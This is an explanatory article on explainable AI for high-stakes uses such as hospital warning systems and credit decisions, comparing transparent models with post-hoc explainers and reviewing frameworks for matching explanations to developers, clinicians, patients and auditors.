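# Matching explanations to the application and its audience: what to require of AI models and explainers in high-stakes use

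## Models, explainers and audiences

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to explain to people how AI systems arrive at their outputs. Before the term existed, MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could already list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Most of today's predictive systems have no such rules. Instead, a learning algorithm fits a model (a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters) to past records, and the model then turns the details of a new case into a prediction. When a model has thousands or millions of parameters, nobody can read the reasons for a prediction off them, and people call the model a black box. Hospitals, lenders and payment companies use such models in decisions about individual people. Those who build the models,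 act on their outputs or live with the results want different things explained.

### One warning, four audiences

CONCERN is an early-warning system that two hospitals of the Mass General Brigham group in Massachusetts introduced in 2020. It estimates a patient's risk of deteriorating and shows it as a green, yellow or red circle beside the patient's name. Its inputs are the content and frequency of nurses' notes, how often nurses take vital signs and comment on them, and what medication they give. Nurses keep records differently when they are worried about a patient, and the model uses that pattern.

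A developer wants to know whether a red warning reflects a deteriorating patient or only heavy documentation. Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 clinicians who worked with CONCERN for *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*. One physician recalled a yellow circle that resulted from heavy documentation for unrelated reasons. A nurse doubted that the frequency of notes could predict anything, since nurses write the note at the end of the shift whether or not something has happened. To find faults like these, a developer needs technical detail about the data and the choice of inputs, and comparisons between cases.

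One physician wanted to know which vital signs or other factors were "making the score change". Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, describe a similar case, in which a doctor is warned of possible heart failure. They expect the doctor to want the relevant factors in order of concern, how the patient's outlook compares with other patients', and how that outlook would shift if some factors changed.

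Patients have different questions from other audiences, and a table of model parameters does not answer them. In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, Benda, Desai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 patients, along with health professionals and developers, about a model that predicts postpartum depression. The tool recommended a mental-health referral above a risk of 30%, and patients struggled to understand what the number meant in practice or why the threshold was set there. They wanted to know how accurate the prediction was for them personally, and many wanted a professional to talk them through it. Some feared that a high score would lead child protective services to get involved.

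A regulator or auditor needs to understand more than a single patient's case. Gilpin and colleagues list the system's mechanisms, its training data, the medical practice built into it and the trail of human decisions around it, because the regulator may have to settle who was responsible. *Artificial intelligence explainability* places the regulator's need for explanations before a system goes into service, and that of expert users and the people a prediction concerns at the time of the decision.

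Each group's existing knowledge limits which explanations it can use. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) rates developers as high in technical knowledge and low in knowledge of the field of application, doctors and bankers as the reverse, and patients and customers as low in both.

### Model and explainer

CONCERN's red circle is the output of a model. Clicking on it opens a dashboard that ranks five categories of input by their importance for that patient. An explainer, which is a procedure that extracts an explanation from a model, produces this ranking. The distinction matters because an accurate model may come with a misleading explainer, and a good explainer may reveal that a model is bad.

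Some models need very little from an explainer. Suppose a ward gives each patient two points for a hospital admission in the past six months, one for age over 75 and one for low blood sodium, and flags anyone with three points or more. This model is transparent, meaning that a person can read and follow its structure. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished three meanings of transparency.

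A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. A person can do this for the ward score in seconds. What counts as reasonable is a matter of judgement, and Lipton points out that the effort doesn't always match the model's size. A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in a prediction. A tree twelve questions deep can hold 4,095 questions, but the prediction for any one patient uses only twelve of them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of transparent models, keeps its standard decision trees simulatable by limiting their depth.

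Decomposability means that every input, parameter and step of a model has a meaning of its own. For example, a question in a decision tree might pick out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150, which any nurse understands. Models with heavily engineered or anonymous inputs are not decomposable. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (Sokol and Vogt, 2023) gives the example of a short weighted sum that anyone can compute but nobody can learn from, because its inputs are embeddings, numbers that stand for complex data and that no person can interpret. Even meaningful parts can mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

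Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. Training a linear model, which predicts from a weighted sum of its inputs, provably converges on a unique solution, but Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. Such a guarantee matters to a developer who has to retrain a model on new data, though it gives a patient almost no information.

The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three properties as nested, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This is true only if simulatability is defined strictly, as the sum over embeddings shows. Lipton's more important conclusion is that no family of models is inherently transparent. A linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

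### Kinds of post-hoc explanation

When a model is too complex to read, its users usually turn to a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after training.

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to one prediction. If the average risk on a ward is 10% and one patient's is 34%, an attribution might assign 15 of the 24 extra percentage points to a recent admission, 6 to age and 3 to low sodium. SHAP, one of the two best-known methods, calculates these shares with a formula from game theory.

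A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates the complex one, either everywhere or only for cases close to the one being explained. LIME, a well-known method, queries the complex model on many inputs similar to a single case and fits a linear model with few terms to the outputs. The weights of that linear model serve as feature attributions, so LIME is classed as both a surrogate method and a feature attribution method.

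A counterfactual explanation describes how the inputs would have had to differ for the outcome to change. For a 78-year-old with a recent admission and normal sodium, the explanation is that the ward score would not have flagged the patient without that admission. For complex models, a search algorithm looks for a small change to the inputs that would change the outcome.

Heat maps, or saliency maps, mark the regions of an image said to have influenced a prediction, often by calculating how strongly the output would respond to a slight change in each pixel. Lipton warns that such a map holds only for one image, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

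Explanation by similar examples presents the past cases that the model treats as most like the present one. With a neural network, the explainer compares the internal values the network computes for each case and retrieves the nearest neighbours. Doctors reason in a similar way when they cite case studies to support a treatment.

Research has partly moved on from feature attribution to other kinds of explanation. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Explanations in terms of human concepts accounted for 31% of the papers, mechanistic interpretability (the study of a network's internal workings) for 19%, and feature attribution and saliency maps together for 18%. In their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, however, 70.6% reported using feature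 attribution.

### Fidelity, intelligibility and usefulness

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Intelligibility is whether a given audience can follow the explanation, and usefulness is whether it helps that audience do its task. People who call an explanation "good" often mean only one of the three.

A full printout of the 4,095-question tree has perfect fidelity because it is the model, but no nurse could take it in. Many of the clinicians interviewed about CONCERN wanted to hear the one feature or value that had turned a patient yellow or red. That explanation would be easy to understand, but Schwartz and colleagues reply that many predictive systems do not allow such a simplification, and that reading the answer as a cause would be inaccurate.

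An explanation can also be faithful and clear but useless to the person who receives it. Moshkovitz and colleagues mention counterfactuals that alter attributes people cannot change, such as age or race. A loan applicant who learns that the bank would have approved someone ten years younger cannot act on that information, though an auditor looking for age discrimination would find it very useful.

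Asking users whether they are satisfied with an explanation does not test its fidelity. Gilpin and colleagues cite a 1978 psychology experiment in which people accepted empty statements as long as they had the grammatical form of an explanation. Lipton warns that developers who tune explanations to please their audience may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones. Technical tests of fidelity measure different things, so an explanation method may pass one and fail another. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 23.5% of respondents had either assumed fidelity or not evaluated it. The same paper allows that fidelity may be unnecessary in some uses, such as when a person only needs to judge whether to rely on a particular output.

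### What makes a setting high-stakes

A setting is high-stakes when a wrong decision can cost a person their health, liberty or livelihood, and the damage is hard to undo. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, contrast a car's autopilot with an algorithm that recommends food. Developers train and test a model against a numerical target, usually predictive accuracy. Lipton explains that people ask for explanations when this target leaves out something they care about, which is why explanations matter more in high-stakes settings. For example, an employer wants hiring decisions to be productive, ethical and legal, but ethics and legality are hard to write into the target. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for transparent models because a post-hoc explanation is not guaranteed to be true to the black box it describes.

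The stakes of a model depend on how it is used as well as on its subject. Some clinicians told Schwartz and colleagues that they didn't need a detailed explanation of CONCERN because they treated it as one data point among several. Many expected to rely on such systems more at night, when they cover more patients and know them less well. The same red circle then influences their decisions more, so a mistake in it does more harm.

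Incomplete understanding does not rule out benefit either. Several interviewees understood the CONCERN warning system poorly, yet AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, reports that a later trial across two health systems found a 35.6% reduction in mortality risk. The trial tested the whole system, so it does not show whether the explanations contributed.

### "Interpretable" and "explainable"

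Lipton complained in 2016 that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning. Zhong (2026) finds in *GFGE* that some researchers distinguish it from "explainability" and others use the two interchangeably. Those who distinguish them do so in different ways. The white paper *Transparent AI* (2025) uses "interpretability" for how a model functions internally and "explainability" for why it made a particular decision. Moshkovitz and colleagues reserve "interpretable" for models that are readable by design and use "explainable AI" for post-hoc methods. Dhar and colleagues do not distinguish the terms.

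Regulators use "transparency" differently. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, and its Canadian and British counterparts define it as the degree to which appropriate information about a device is communicated clearly to the relevant audiences. That information includes the device's intended use, development and performance, but its logic only "when available". A black box with good documentation could meet this definition while failing all three of Lipton's.

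The confusion arises partly because many disciplines are involved, each with its own intuitions, and partly because whether a model is readable or opaque depends on who is looking at it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) includes this in its definition of a black box, whose opacity can differ for a developer, a domain expert and a lay user. The same paper suggests that some defenders of the field use loose terms so they can change their position under criticism. Researchers have also had little pressure to be exact. Only 11% of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined formally defined what the explanations were meant to achieve.

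The term "ante-hoc interpretable", usually contrasted with "post-hoc", is also ambiguous. Sokol and Vogt found that authors use it for models that are transparent, for models that obey the constraints of their field, and for systems in which the same model produces both the prediction and the explanation. A system can fit one of these descriptions but not another.

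## What to ask of the model and what to ask of the explainer

The phrase "ante-hoc interpretable" has several meanings, so a hospital that orders a model described this way has not yet specified much. Sokol and Vogt break the phrase into separate requirements by asking two questions about the model and three about the explainer, and they judge the answers by the application and the audience. They argue that transparency is necessary for comprehension but not sufficient, because a person can have all the information about how a model works and still not understand it.

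### Reasoning about transparent information

Sokol and Vogt condense the thesis into a formula:

Explainability = Reasoning(Transparency | Context)

The formula means that explainability is reasoning about transparent information, given a context. The vertical bar comes from probability theory, where it means "given", but nobody can use the formula to calculate anything.

Explainability here is a process that ends in understanding. Sokol and Flach, who published an earlier version of the formula in 2021, define it as "insights that lead to understanding", and by understanding they mean more than recall. Someone who has memorised the answers to a set of questions may pass an exam but fail at a related problem. Similarly, someone may know that flipping a switch lights a bulb, but would need to understand circuits to apply that knowledge to other devices. Simulatability therefore does not guarantee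 understanding. A nurse may follow a decision tree for a patient and arrive at the right prediction without knowing why its questions predict the outcome.

In the formula, transparency is the information about the model that is open to reasoning. This information need not come from a transparent model, since Sokol and Flach explicitly include transparent insights into black boxes. The thesis is therefore weaker than it sounds, because it rules out explanations that aren't based on real information about the model but allows black boxes, which Rudin's argument would rule out in high-stakes decisions.

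Reasoning turns information into meaning, and its form depends on the model. It may be logical deduction from facts, comparison with similar cases, or tracing causes through a causal diagram. Either the explainer or the recipient can do the reasoning. Sokol and Flach illustrate why it matters with an object falling from a table. Everyone can see the fall, but how well they understand it depends on how much physics they know.

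The 2023 version of the formula replaces the 2021 version's "Background Knowledge" with "Context", which is broader because it covers the application as well as the recipient. Background knowledge is what the recipient already knows. To understand a linear model's weights, for example, a person has to know what a weight is, whether all inputs are on the same scale, and how correlated inputs can make the weights misleading.

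Most people cannot reason through a very large decision tree, such as the one with 4,095 questions, even though every part of it is open to inspection. Sokol and Flach propose having an algorithm do this reasoning and report something short, such as a similar case with a different prediction.

### Two questions about the model

Sokol and Vogt ask whether the model's components are transparent, which is close to Lipton's decomposability. The ward score meets this requirement because each of its three terms is a fact about the patient with a number of points attached. A weighted sum over embeddings does not meet it, even if it has only a few terms.

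They also ask whether the model processes information sequentially or concurrently. A decision tree is sequential because each answer determines the next question, so a person following one case needs to think about only one question at a time. A linear model is concurrent because every input contributes to the same total, in no particular order. This makes little difference with three terms, as in the ward score, but with 200 terms a person can check any one of them and still be unable to keep track of how they offset each other.

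Sequential processing often makes it hard to summarize how much an input matters overall, because the input may be decisive in one branch of a tree and absent from another. In a linear model, the weight shows an input's overall importance directly, at least when the inputs are on the same scale and not strongly correlated. The order of questions in a tree can also mislead people. Sokol and Flach cite a study by Bell and colleagues in which people without technical training assumed that the question at the top of a tree was the most important one.

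### Three questions about the explainer

Explainers differ in whether people can read their output in parts. Each rule in a list of rules makes sense alone. In a list of feature attributions, each number depends on the values of all the other inputs, so a person who picks out one number may read too much into it, even though the list looks just as easy to divide.

Sokol and Vogt next ask where the information in the explanation comes from and split the answer into provenance and lineage. Provenance is whether the explanation comes from the model itself or from a separate model or data representation that stands in for it. Lineage is how the explainer gets the explanation from that source. The methods range from reading the structure directly to probing inputs and outputs.

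LIME does poorly on both counts, since its weights come from a surrogate model built by probing the complex one. For images, LIME adds a second stand-in by cutting the picture into patches of similar colour and reporting which patches mattered. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, point out that these patches often do not match meaningful parts, such as a dog's ears or tail. They suggest letting users merge and split the patches before the explainer tests their influence.

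Provenance and lineage can come apart. Suppose a program tries thousands of altered loan applications on a black box and finds one that turns a refusal into an approval. The lineage is pure probing. The provenance is nevertheless the model itself, since the model produced both the refusal and the approval. The program may have missed a smaller change, but the change it reports does work. (In 2021 Sokol and Flach used "lineage" for something narrower, namely whether a counterfactual is an artificial case or a real record from the data.)

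The last question is whether a person, an algorithm or both will do the reasoning. Sokol and Vogt distinguish procedural from creative reasoning. Working through the tests in a decision tree in order is procedural, and software does it easily. A physician who combines the result with what she knows about the patient's home life is reasoning creatively, and no fixed procedure covers that.

Leaving the reasoning to people has risks. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. The participants saw feature attributions, a counterfactual, and curves that plot how one applicant's score changes as a single input varies. They generally understood what an explanation showed, but when a question went beyond it, they often made up an answer from plausible assumptions without realizing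 it. For instance, some treated properties of the curves as evidence of how important an input was.

Giving these participants more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct the mistakes. Xuan and colleagues then changed the chatbot so that it first explained what the current explanation could support and why the user's conclusion did not follow, before giving a second explanation that answered the question. In an online study with 316 participants, this version significantly improved people's ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. The participants were lay people considering an imaginary credit case, so clinicians might do better or worse. Even so, an explainer that leaves its audience to draw their own conclusions should probably also state what not to conclude.

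### Where "transparent" and "post-hoc" overlap

A counterfactual taken from a decision tree is post-hoc by the ordinary definition, because a separate procedure produces it after training, yet it is exactly true to the model. It is an exception to the usual division, which pairs transparent models with trustworthy explanations and post-hoc methods with doubtful ones.

Each question in an ordinary decision tree splits the cases at one value of one input. As *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) sets out, the cases that reach a leaf (an end point of the tree, which gives the prediction) therefore fill a box, such as "age over 75 and sodium below 135". A program can find the exact smallest change that alters a prediction by measuring the distance from the present case to every box with a different prediction and picking the nearest.

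Sokol and Flach built a system of this kind, Glass-Box, which answered spoken or typed questions about loan decisions made by a decision tree. They call its explainer "ante-hoc" because the predictions and the explanations come from the same model. Someone who classifies explainers by timing would call it post-hoc. Either way, the answers to Sokol and Vogt's questions are the same. The provenance is the tree, and the lineage is a search through its leaves.

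The opposite case is a sparse linear model, one with very few terms, whose inputs are embeddings. An explanation read from its weights comes directly from the model, but readers learn nothing from it because they can't interpret the inputs. A developer could translate the inputs into terms people understand, but the explanation would then depend on how good the translation is.

### One tree, three readers

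In this invented example, a hospital uses a decision tree to predict whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days of going home. The tree has 39 yes-or-no questions and 40 leaves, of which 14 predict readmission and 26 do not. Five answers lead one patient to a leaf that predicts readmission: she has had another admission in the past six months, her haemoglobin is low, she takes eight or more medicines, she lives alone, and she has no follow-up appointment within seven days.

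An auditor gets the whole tree and can read its 39 questions to check whether any of them uses an input that the hospital should not use, and whether "lives alone" appears where it might disadvantage poorer patients. This takes patience, but the auditor doesn't need a further explainer.

The nurse who prepares the discharge gets the five conditions on the woman's path. All five are true of her, but some may not affect the prediction. If every patient with the same other four answers ends up in a readmission leaf, whatever their haemoglobin, then the haemoglobin condition makes no difference, and a nurse who follows up the blood test because of it is wasting time.

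Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found that unneeded conditions are common. They trained trees on public datasets with two learning tools, and on average 32.1% of the paths from one tool and 46.9% from the other contained at least one condition that the prediction did not need. In one tree with 42 paths, about the size of the hospital's, the share was 33%. Some redundancy is unavoidable. A tree that flags anyone with at least one of ten warning signs must contain a path on which nine signs are absent and the tenth is present, although the tenth alone is enough to flag the person.

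Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not be called interpretable if the word means that their explanations are short. But their own algorithms can remove the unneeded conditions in well under a second for a typical tree, which softens this conclusion. The nurse can therefore have a shorter list that is just as true, though producing it takes an extra processing step.

The program shows the patient the smallest change to her answers that leads to a leaf with a different prediction. It compares her answers with the 26 leaves that do not predict readmission and finds two that differ from her case in a single answer. One is right next to her own leaf, and she would have reached it with a follow-up appointment within seven days. The other is in a distant part of the tree, which she would have reached without the earlier admission. Sokol and Flach note that a distant leaf can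 require as few changed answers as a neighbouring one, because the two paths may have few inputs in common.

Nobody can undo the earlier admission, so the program should report the appointment. Glass-Box allowed for this by letting users rule out particular inputs and ask again. The program should also warn that an appointment would change the prediction but might not keep the woman out of hospital, because the tree has learned which facts go together in past records, not what causes readmission. Sokol and Flach want explainers to make that limit explicit.

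| | Auditor: the whole tree | Nurse: one path | Patient: the smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the components transparent? | Yes | Yes | Partly; "haemoglobin" may mean nothing to her |
| Sequential or concurrent? | Sequential | Sequential | Sequential |
| Does the explanation divide into parts? | Yes, branch by branch | Yes, condition by condition | No, it is a single statement |
| Provenance | The tree | The tree | The tree |
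| Lineage | Direct reading | Direct reading, then removal of unneeded conditions | Search through the leaves |
| Who does the reasoning? | The auditor | Software shortens the path; the nurse interprets it | Software finds the change; the patient and her nurse decide what to do about it |

All three explanations are faithful because they come from the tree itself. They differ in how much processing it takes to produce them from the tree and in how much of the reasoning the reader has to do.

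The table also helps if a supplier later offers the hospital a more accurate model that combines 500 trees, known as a tree ensemble. Each tree is still readable, but the prediction depends on all of them. The auditor loses the most, since nobody can take in 500 trees, and the nurse no longer has a single path to look at.

The patient may lose nothing if the hospital uses a tree ensemble instead of a transparent model. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) showed in *Counterfactual Maps* that the predictions of a tree ensemble also form boxes, though very many of them, and that the best counterfactual is again the nearest point in a box with a different prediction. After a one-time preparation, their algorithm finds that point in milliseconds and proves that no smaller change would alter the prediction. If the patient were the only audience, the hospital would have no reason to insist on a transparent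 model, but the auditor's needs give it a reason.

### What the questions leave undecided

Sokol and Vogt decline to recommend answers for particular settings. The hospital can use their questions to describe what each reader would lose under the new model, but not to decide whether the gain in accuracy is worth the loss to the auditor. Other researchers have proposed procedures for deriving requirements from a purpose and an audience, and the hospital would need a procedure of this kind to make that decision.

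The auditor's column also doesn't account for size. A tree with 4,000 leaves would get the same entries as the tree with 40 (transparent components, sequential processing, direct reading), but no auditor could use it. The formula does cover this case, since a person cannot reason about 4,000 leaves in any ordinary context, but the judgement then depends entirely on "context", which has no threshold or method of measurement.

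The five questions also leave out accuracy. A tree that misses half of the readmissions could pass on every one of them.

Finally, the 2023 paper presents no experiment. We don't know whether two assessors would classify the same explainer in the same way. They might disagree about the nurse's shortened path, for example, if one called its lineage direct reading and the other called it an algorithmic reconstruction. We also don't know whether good answers to the questions go along with better understanding. A hospital could test this by giving some nurses the full path, others the shortened one and others a counterfactual, and counting how many wrong predictions each group catches.

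The lack of such tests is typical of the field. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) starts from 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability. Only 237 claimed that their methods were explainable to humans, and 56% of those tested that claim with people. Many recruited college students, and 13 did not report how many people took part. Of the 617 conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness but only 11% included a user study. Among the researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 44.1% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty.

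### Testing the parts of an explainer

Sokol and Vogt (2024) argue in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* that an explainer is an assembly of parts, though researchers treat it as a single object. One part extracts information from the model, another presents it as text, a chart or a picture, and a third handles the exchange with the user. The extracting part may itself have several components. In LIME, one translates the inputs into readable features, one generates similar cases, and one fits the explanation to the results. If users of LIME make bad decisions, a test of the whole system does not reveal which component is at fault.

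Their approach follows software engineering, where programmers test each unit alone, then groups of units, then the whole application, and finally whether it meets its users' needs. For the patient's explanation in the readmission example, a unit test would check that the search returns the nearest of the 26 leaves. The next test would check that the program turns the result into a correct sentence. A system test would cover the whole process, from the patient's record to the printed letter. The last test would give the letter to patients who are about to go home and check whether they understand it and can act on it.

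Sokol and Vogt separate technical correctness from social effectiveness because an incorrect explanation that people find clear and convincing is dangerous, whereas a correct one that nobody understands is wasted effort. It therefore makes sense to establish correctness before recruiting anyone for a user study.

Testing the model and the explainer separately also helps when a user rejects an explanation. The explainer may have misdescribed the model, it may have accurately described a model that relies on a coincidence in its training data, or the model may be right and the user mistaken. Each problem needs a different fix, and someone who has already verified the explainer can rule out the first. Separate testing also covers the quality of the model, which the five questions of 2023 left out.

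Tests with people have to take place in the setting where the explanation will be used. Sokol and Vogt cite evidence that studies with real experts, real tasks and real data can give very different results from simplified ones. Such studies, known as application-grounded evaluations, are expensive and hard to repeat, which is another reason to find technical faults before running them.

Sokol and Vogt propose two exemptions to save effort. Explainers of transparent models would need testing only with people, since their output is true to the model by construction. New algorithms for counterfactuals would need only technical tests, since earlier research has established that people find counterfactuals useful.

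Both exemptions go too far. Izza and colleagues found redundant conditions in explanations that were true. That is a technical fault, and a technical test is the way to find it. As for counterfactuals, Sokol and Vogt themselves warn that findings from user studies tend not to carry over between settings. A discharged patient is in a very different position from a loan applicant, so the hospital would still have to test its letter on patients.

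Like the earlier paper, the 2024 paper gives no step-by-step method. Sokol and Vogt leave templates, protocols and designs for user studies to future work.

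## Deriving requirements from purpose and audience

A hospital using Sokol and Vogt's five questions still has to work out for itself what each reader needs. Several research groups have proposed procedures or checklists for this. Some of these lead to a type of explanation, others to a list of desirable properties or a form to fill in.

Some systems need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, exempt systems whose mistakes have no significant consequences. They also exempt systems that people have studied and tested so thoroughly in real use that they trust the decisions despite knowing the system is imperfect. Their examples include postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Collision avoidance is high-stakes, so in their view high stakes alone do not create a need for explanation.

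Like Lipton, they trace the need to what they call incompleteness, a gap in how the developers defined the problem. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how far off a noisy sensor is likely to be. But if a clinical system aims only to lower cholesterol and ignores whether patients will keep taking the drug, no error estimate will reveal the omission. A doctor who sees the reasons for a recommendation might notice it.

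### Starting from the audience

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) starts from how organisations used explanations in practice. It draws on interviews with about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 interviewees were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanations, and the rest described how companies, research institutes and non-profits had used them.

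In five of the eight deployments the paper lists, the engineers who had built the model received the explanations and used them to find faults. In the other three, the explanations went to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None went to borrowers or patients.

The interviews suggest why. One insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium. The calculation took too long and often picked out highly unusual drivers who influenced everybody's premium. Other organisations worried that explanations would reflect coincidences in the data or leak private information. Many had no method for deciding why they wanted an explanation.

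Bhatt and colleagues propose three steps. An organisation first identifies who will receive the explanation. It then asks those people what the model would have to explain for them "to understand, trust, or contest" a prediction. Finally, it establishes how they will use the explanation. They may only read it, as a check or as the reason for a decision, or they may send back corrections that change the model. Once the requirements are clear, the organisation consults the same people again.

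The three steps produce a statement of who needs what and why, without specifying a method. The interviews are good evidence of the problem, at least as it stood in 2020 among organisations that mostly belonged to one non-profit, the Partnership on AI, but they don't show that the three steps solve it. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Quality Properties to Practice* that people tend to say yes when asked directly whether they want an explanation, because the downsides do not occur to them.

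In *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare*, Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar instead assign types of explanation to five medical audiences in advance. Their five types are feature attributions, similar past cases, counterfactuals, surrogate models (which may be rules or an equation) and concept-based explanations. A concept-based explanation tests whether a network uses an idea that the user supplies through examples. For instance, a dermatologist could collect images of moles with and without an irregular border and check whether the network's internal values separate the two groups. The test does not show how much the border contributed to any one prediction.

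Patients typically ask which of their characteristics led to the prediction, which other patients are similar and what they could change. Imrie and colleagues match these questions with attributions, examples and counterfactuals. They recommend the same three types for clinicians, along with concept-based explanations. They recommend attributions and concepts for developers, attributions, surrogates and counterfactuals for medical researchers, and all five types for regulators.

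Sometimes the audience's own rules determine the choice. The American Joint Committee on Cancer requires risk models to have an explicit equation, so a developer with a black box would first have to convert it into an equation. Most of the assignments, though, are informed judgement, because Imrie and colleagues did not run a study with any of the five audiences.

### From the reason to a class of method

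*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2021) starts with the reason for wanting an explanation. Someone may want to check a property that accuracy figures do not capture, such as whether the model relies on inappropriate inputs. A clinician may have to justify a decision to a colleague or patient, which the paper calls managing social interaction. A researcher may hope to learn something new about a disease.

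The reason for an explanation determines how to weigh fidelity against intelligibility. A faithful explanation is sound (true to the model) and complete (containing enough information to work out the model's output). An intelligible explanation is short and clear (giving a single rationale that stays similar for similar cases).

1. Decide how much explainability matters compared with predictive performance. If it does not matter, use the most accurate model and save the cost of explaining it. If it is essential, use a transparent model. If it matters somewhat, go on to step 2.
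2. Compare a complex model with a transparent one on the task. Unless the complex model is substantially better, use the transparent one. If it is substantially better, keep it and add a post-hoc explanation.
3. Decide whether the post-hoc explanation needs fidelity or intelligibility more. For checking a model or discovering something new, fidelity matters more, and the recommended method is a surrogate model. For justifying a decision to other people, intelligibility matters more, and the recommended method is a feature attribution or an example.

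Step 2 is useful because it makes developers build the transparent model and measure the difference, which they might otherwise assume.

Step 3 is weaker. A surrogate is complete in the sense that a person can compute a prediction from it, but the black box may predict something else. Markus and colleagues suggest measuring how often the two agree. They also class LIME as a surrogate method, so a developer who needs fidelity could follow their advice and choose LIME. Bhatt and colleagues describe LIME's explanations as fragile because they depend on a random sample of nearby cases. Markus and colleagues also underrate counterfactuals. They found no way to measure the soundness of example-based explanations, which they say include counterfactuals, but the algorithm of Khouna and colleagues proves that its counterfactuals for tree ensembles are correct.

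Markus and colleagues based the framework on a review of five years of literature, and they call it a proposal that still needs evaluation in practice. They also acknowledge an ethical argument against step 1. Giving up accuracy for an explanation may harm patients, and in some experiments people preferred accuracy in health care.

### Which properties matter for which task

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, found that people want both fidelity and intelligibility for some tasks, although Step 3 treats the two as competing. They asked 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 online workers with investing experience to rate twelve properties of an explanation from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). Each expert considered one of five applications, including medical diagnosis and loan decisions, while the online workers all considered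 an investment adviser. The table gives the mean ratings for five of the properties, with both groups combined.

| Property | Supporting a decision | Learning about a field | Auditing a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity: true to how the model works | 4.22 | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| Completeness: covers everything the model uses, or applies to many predictions | 3.34 | 4.03 | 4.28 |
| Stability: stays consistent for similar cases | 3.88 | 4.27 | 3.97 |
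| Comprehensibility: easy to understand | 4.07 | 4.19 | 3.60 |
| Actionability: helps the user decide what to do next | 3.97 | 3.55 | 3.34 |

Completeness varies the most, by almost a point between decision support and auditing. One expert explained that decision-makers usually do not need to understand the whole system, but do need to know how certain a prediction is.

Communicating the model's uncertainty received the highest rating for decision support (4.31), followed by openness about the explanation's own limits (4.24). Openness about limits also ranked second for auditing (4.36), behind fidelity. Liao and colleagues point out that few explanation methods communicate either the model's uncertainty or their own limits. Compactness came last for decision support (3.09), but the same people rated comprehensibility at 4.07, so they apparently did not equate a short explanation with an easy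 one.

These ratings are opinions about imagined tasks, and nobody measured whether explanations with the favoured properties led to better decisions. The ratings did not differ significantly between the five applications, but only about seven experts considered each one, so this is weak evidence that the application does not matter. The end users were investors, and a nurse's priorities could be quite different.

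### Writing the requirements down

Once a team knows its requirements, it has to compare them with what a particular explainer offers. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) proposes a standard document for this comparison, with 36 items under five headings. Functional items include the kinds of model an explainer works with and how long it takes to run. Operational items cover the intended audience and what background knowledge it needs. Usability items include soundness, brevity and whether the user can ask for a different explanation. Safety items cover what information an explanation reveals and whether it stays the same on repeated runs. Validation items record any tests of the explainer, with or without human participants.

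A completed sheet can expose problems that a list of audiences and explanation types does not. The insurer with the slow calculation would have seen the item on computing time early. Imrie and colleagues suggest showing patients examples of similar patients, but Sokol and Flach warn that explanations of nearest-neighbour models can reveal records from the training data, which in a hospital belong to other patients. Sokol and Flach also advise stating whether each entry describes the method in theory or the software, since the software may lack properties that the method has in theory.

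Sokol and Flach took their items from criteria that other researchers had proposed or used, so the sheet is broad. It does not rank the items or set pass marks.

*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) uses only three categories to specify what an explanation must provide: source, depth and scope. The source is either the process that made the decision or a reconstruction from outside that process. Depth is how far back the explanation goes. It may only name the inputs that mattered, show how the model used them, or also trace the model's behaviour to its training. The scope is either a particular decision or the model's behaviour in general.

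The depth of an explanation matters most after a failure. In one of Sheh and Monteath's examples, a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A heat map could show which part of the image led to the error, but investigators would also want to know what in the training caused it, because the same fault may produce errors elsewhere. For a household robot that takes an odd route, however, they accept a plausible reconstruction.

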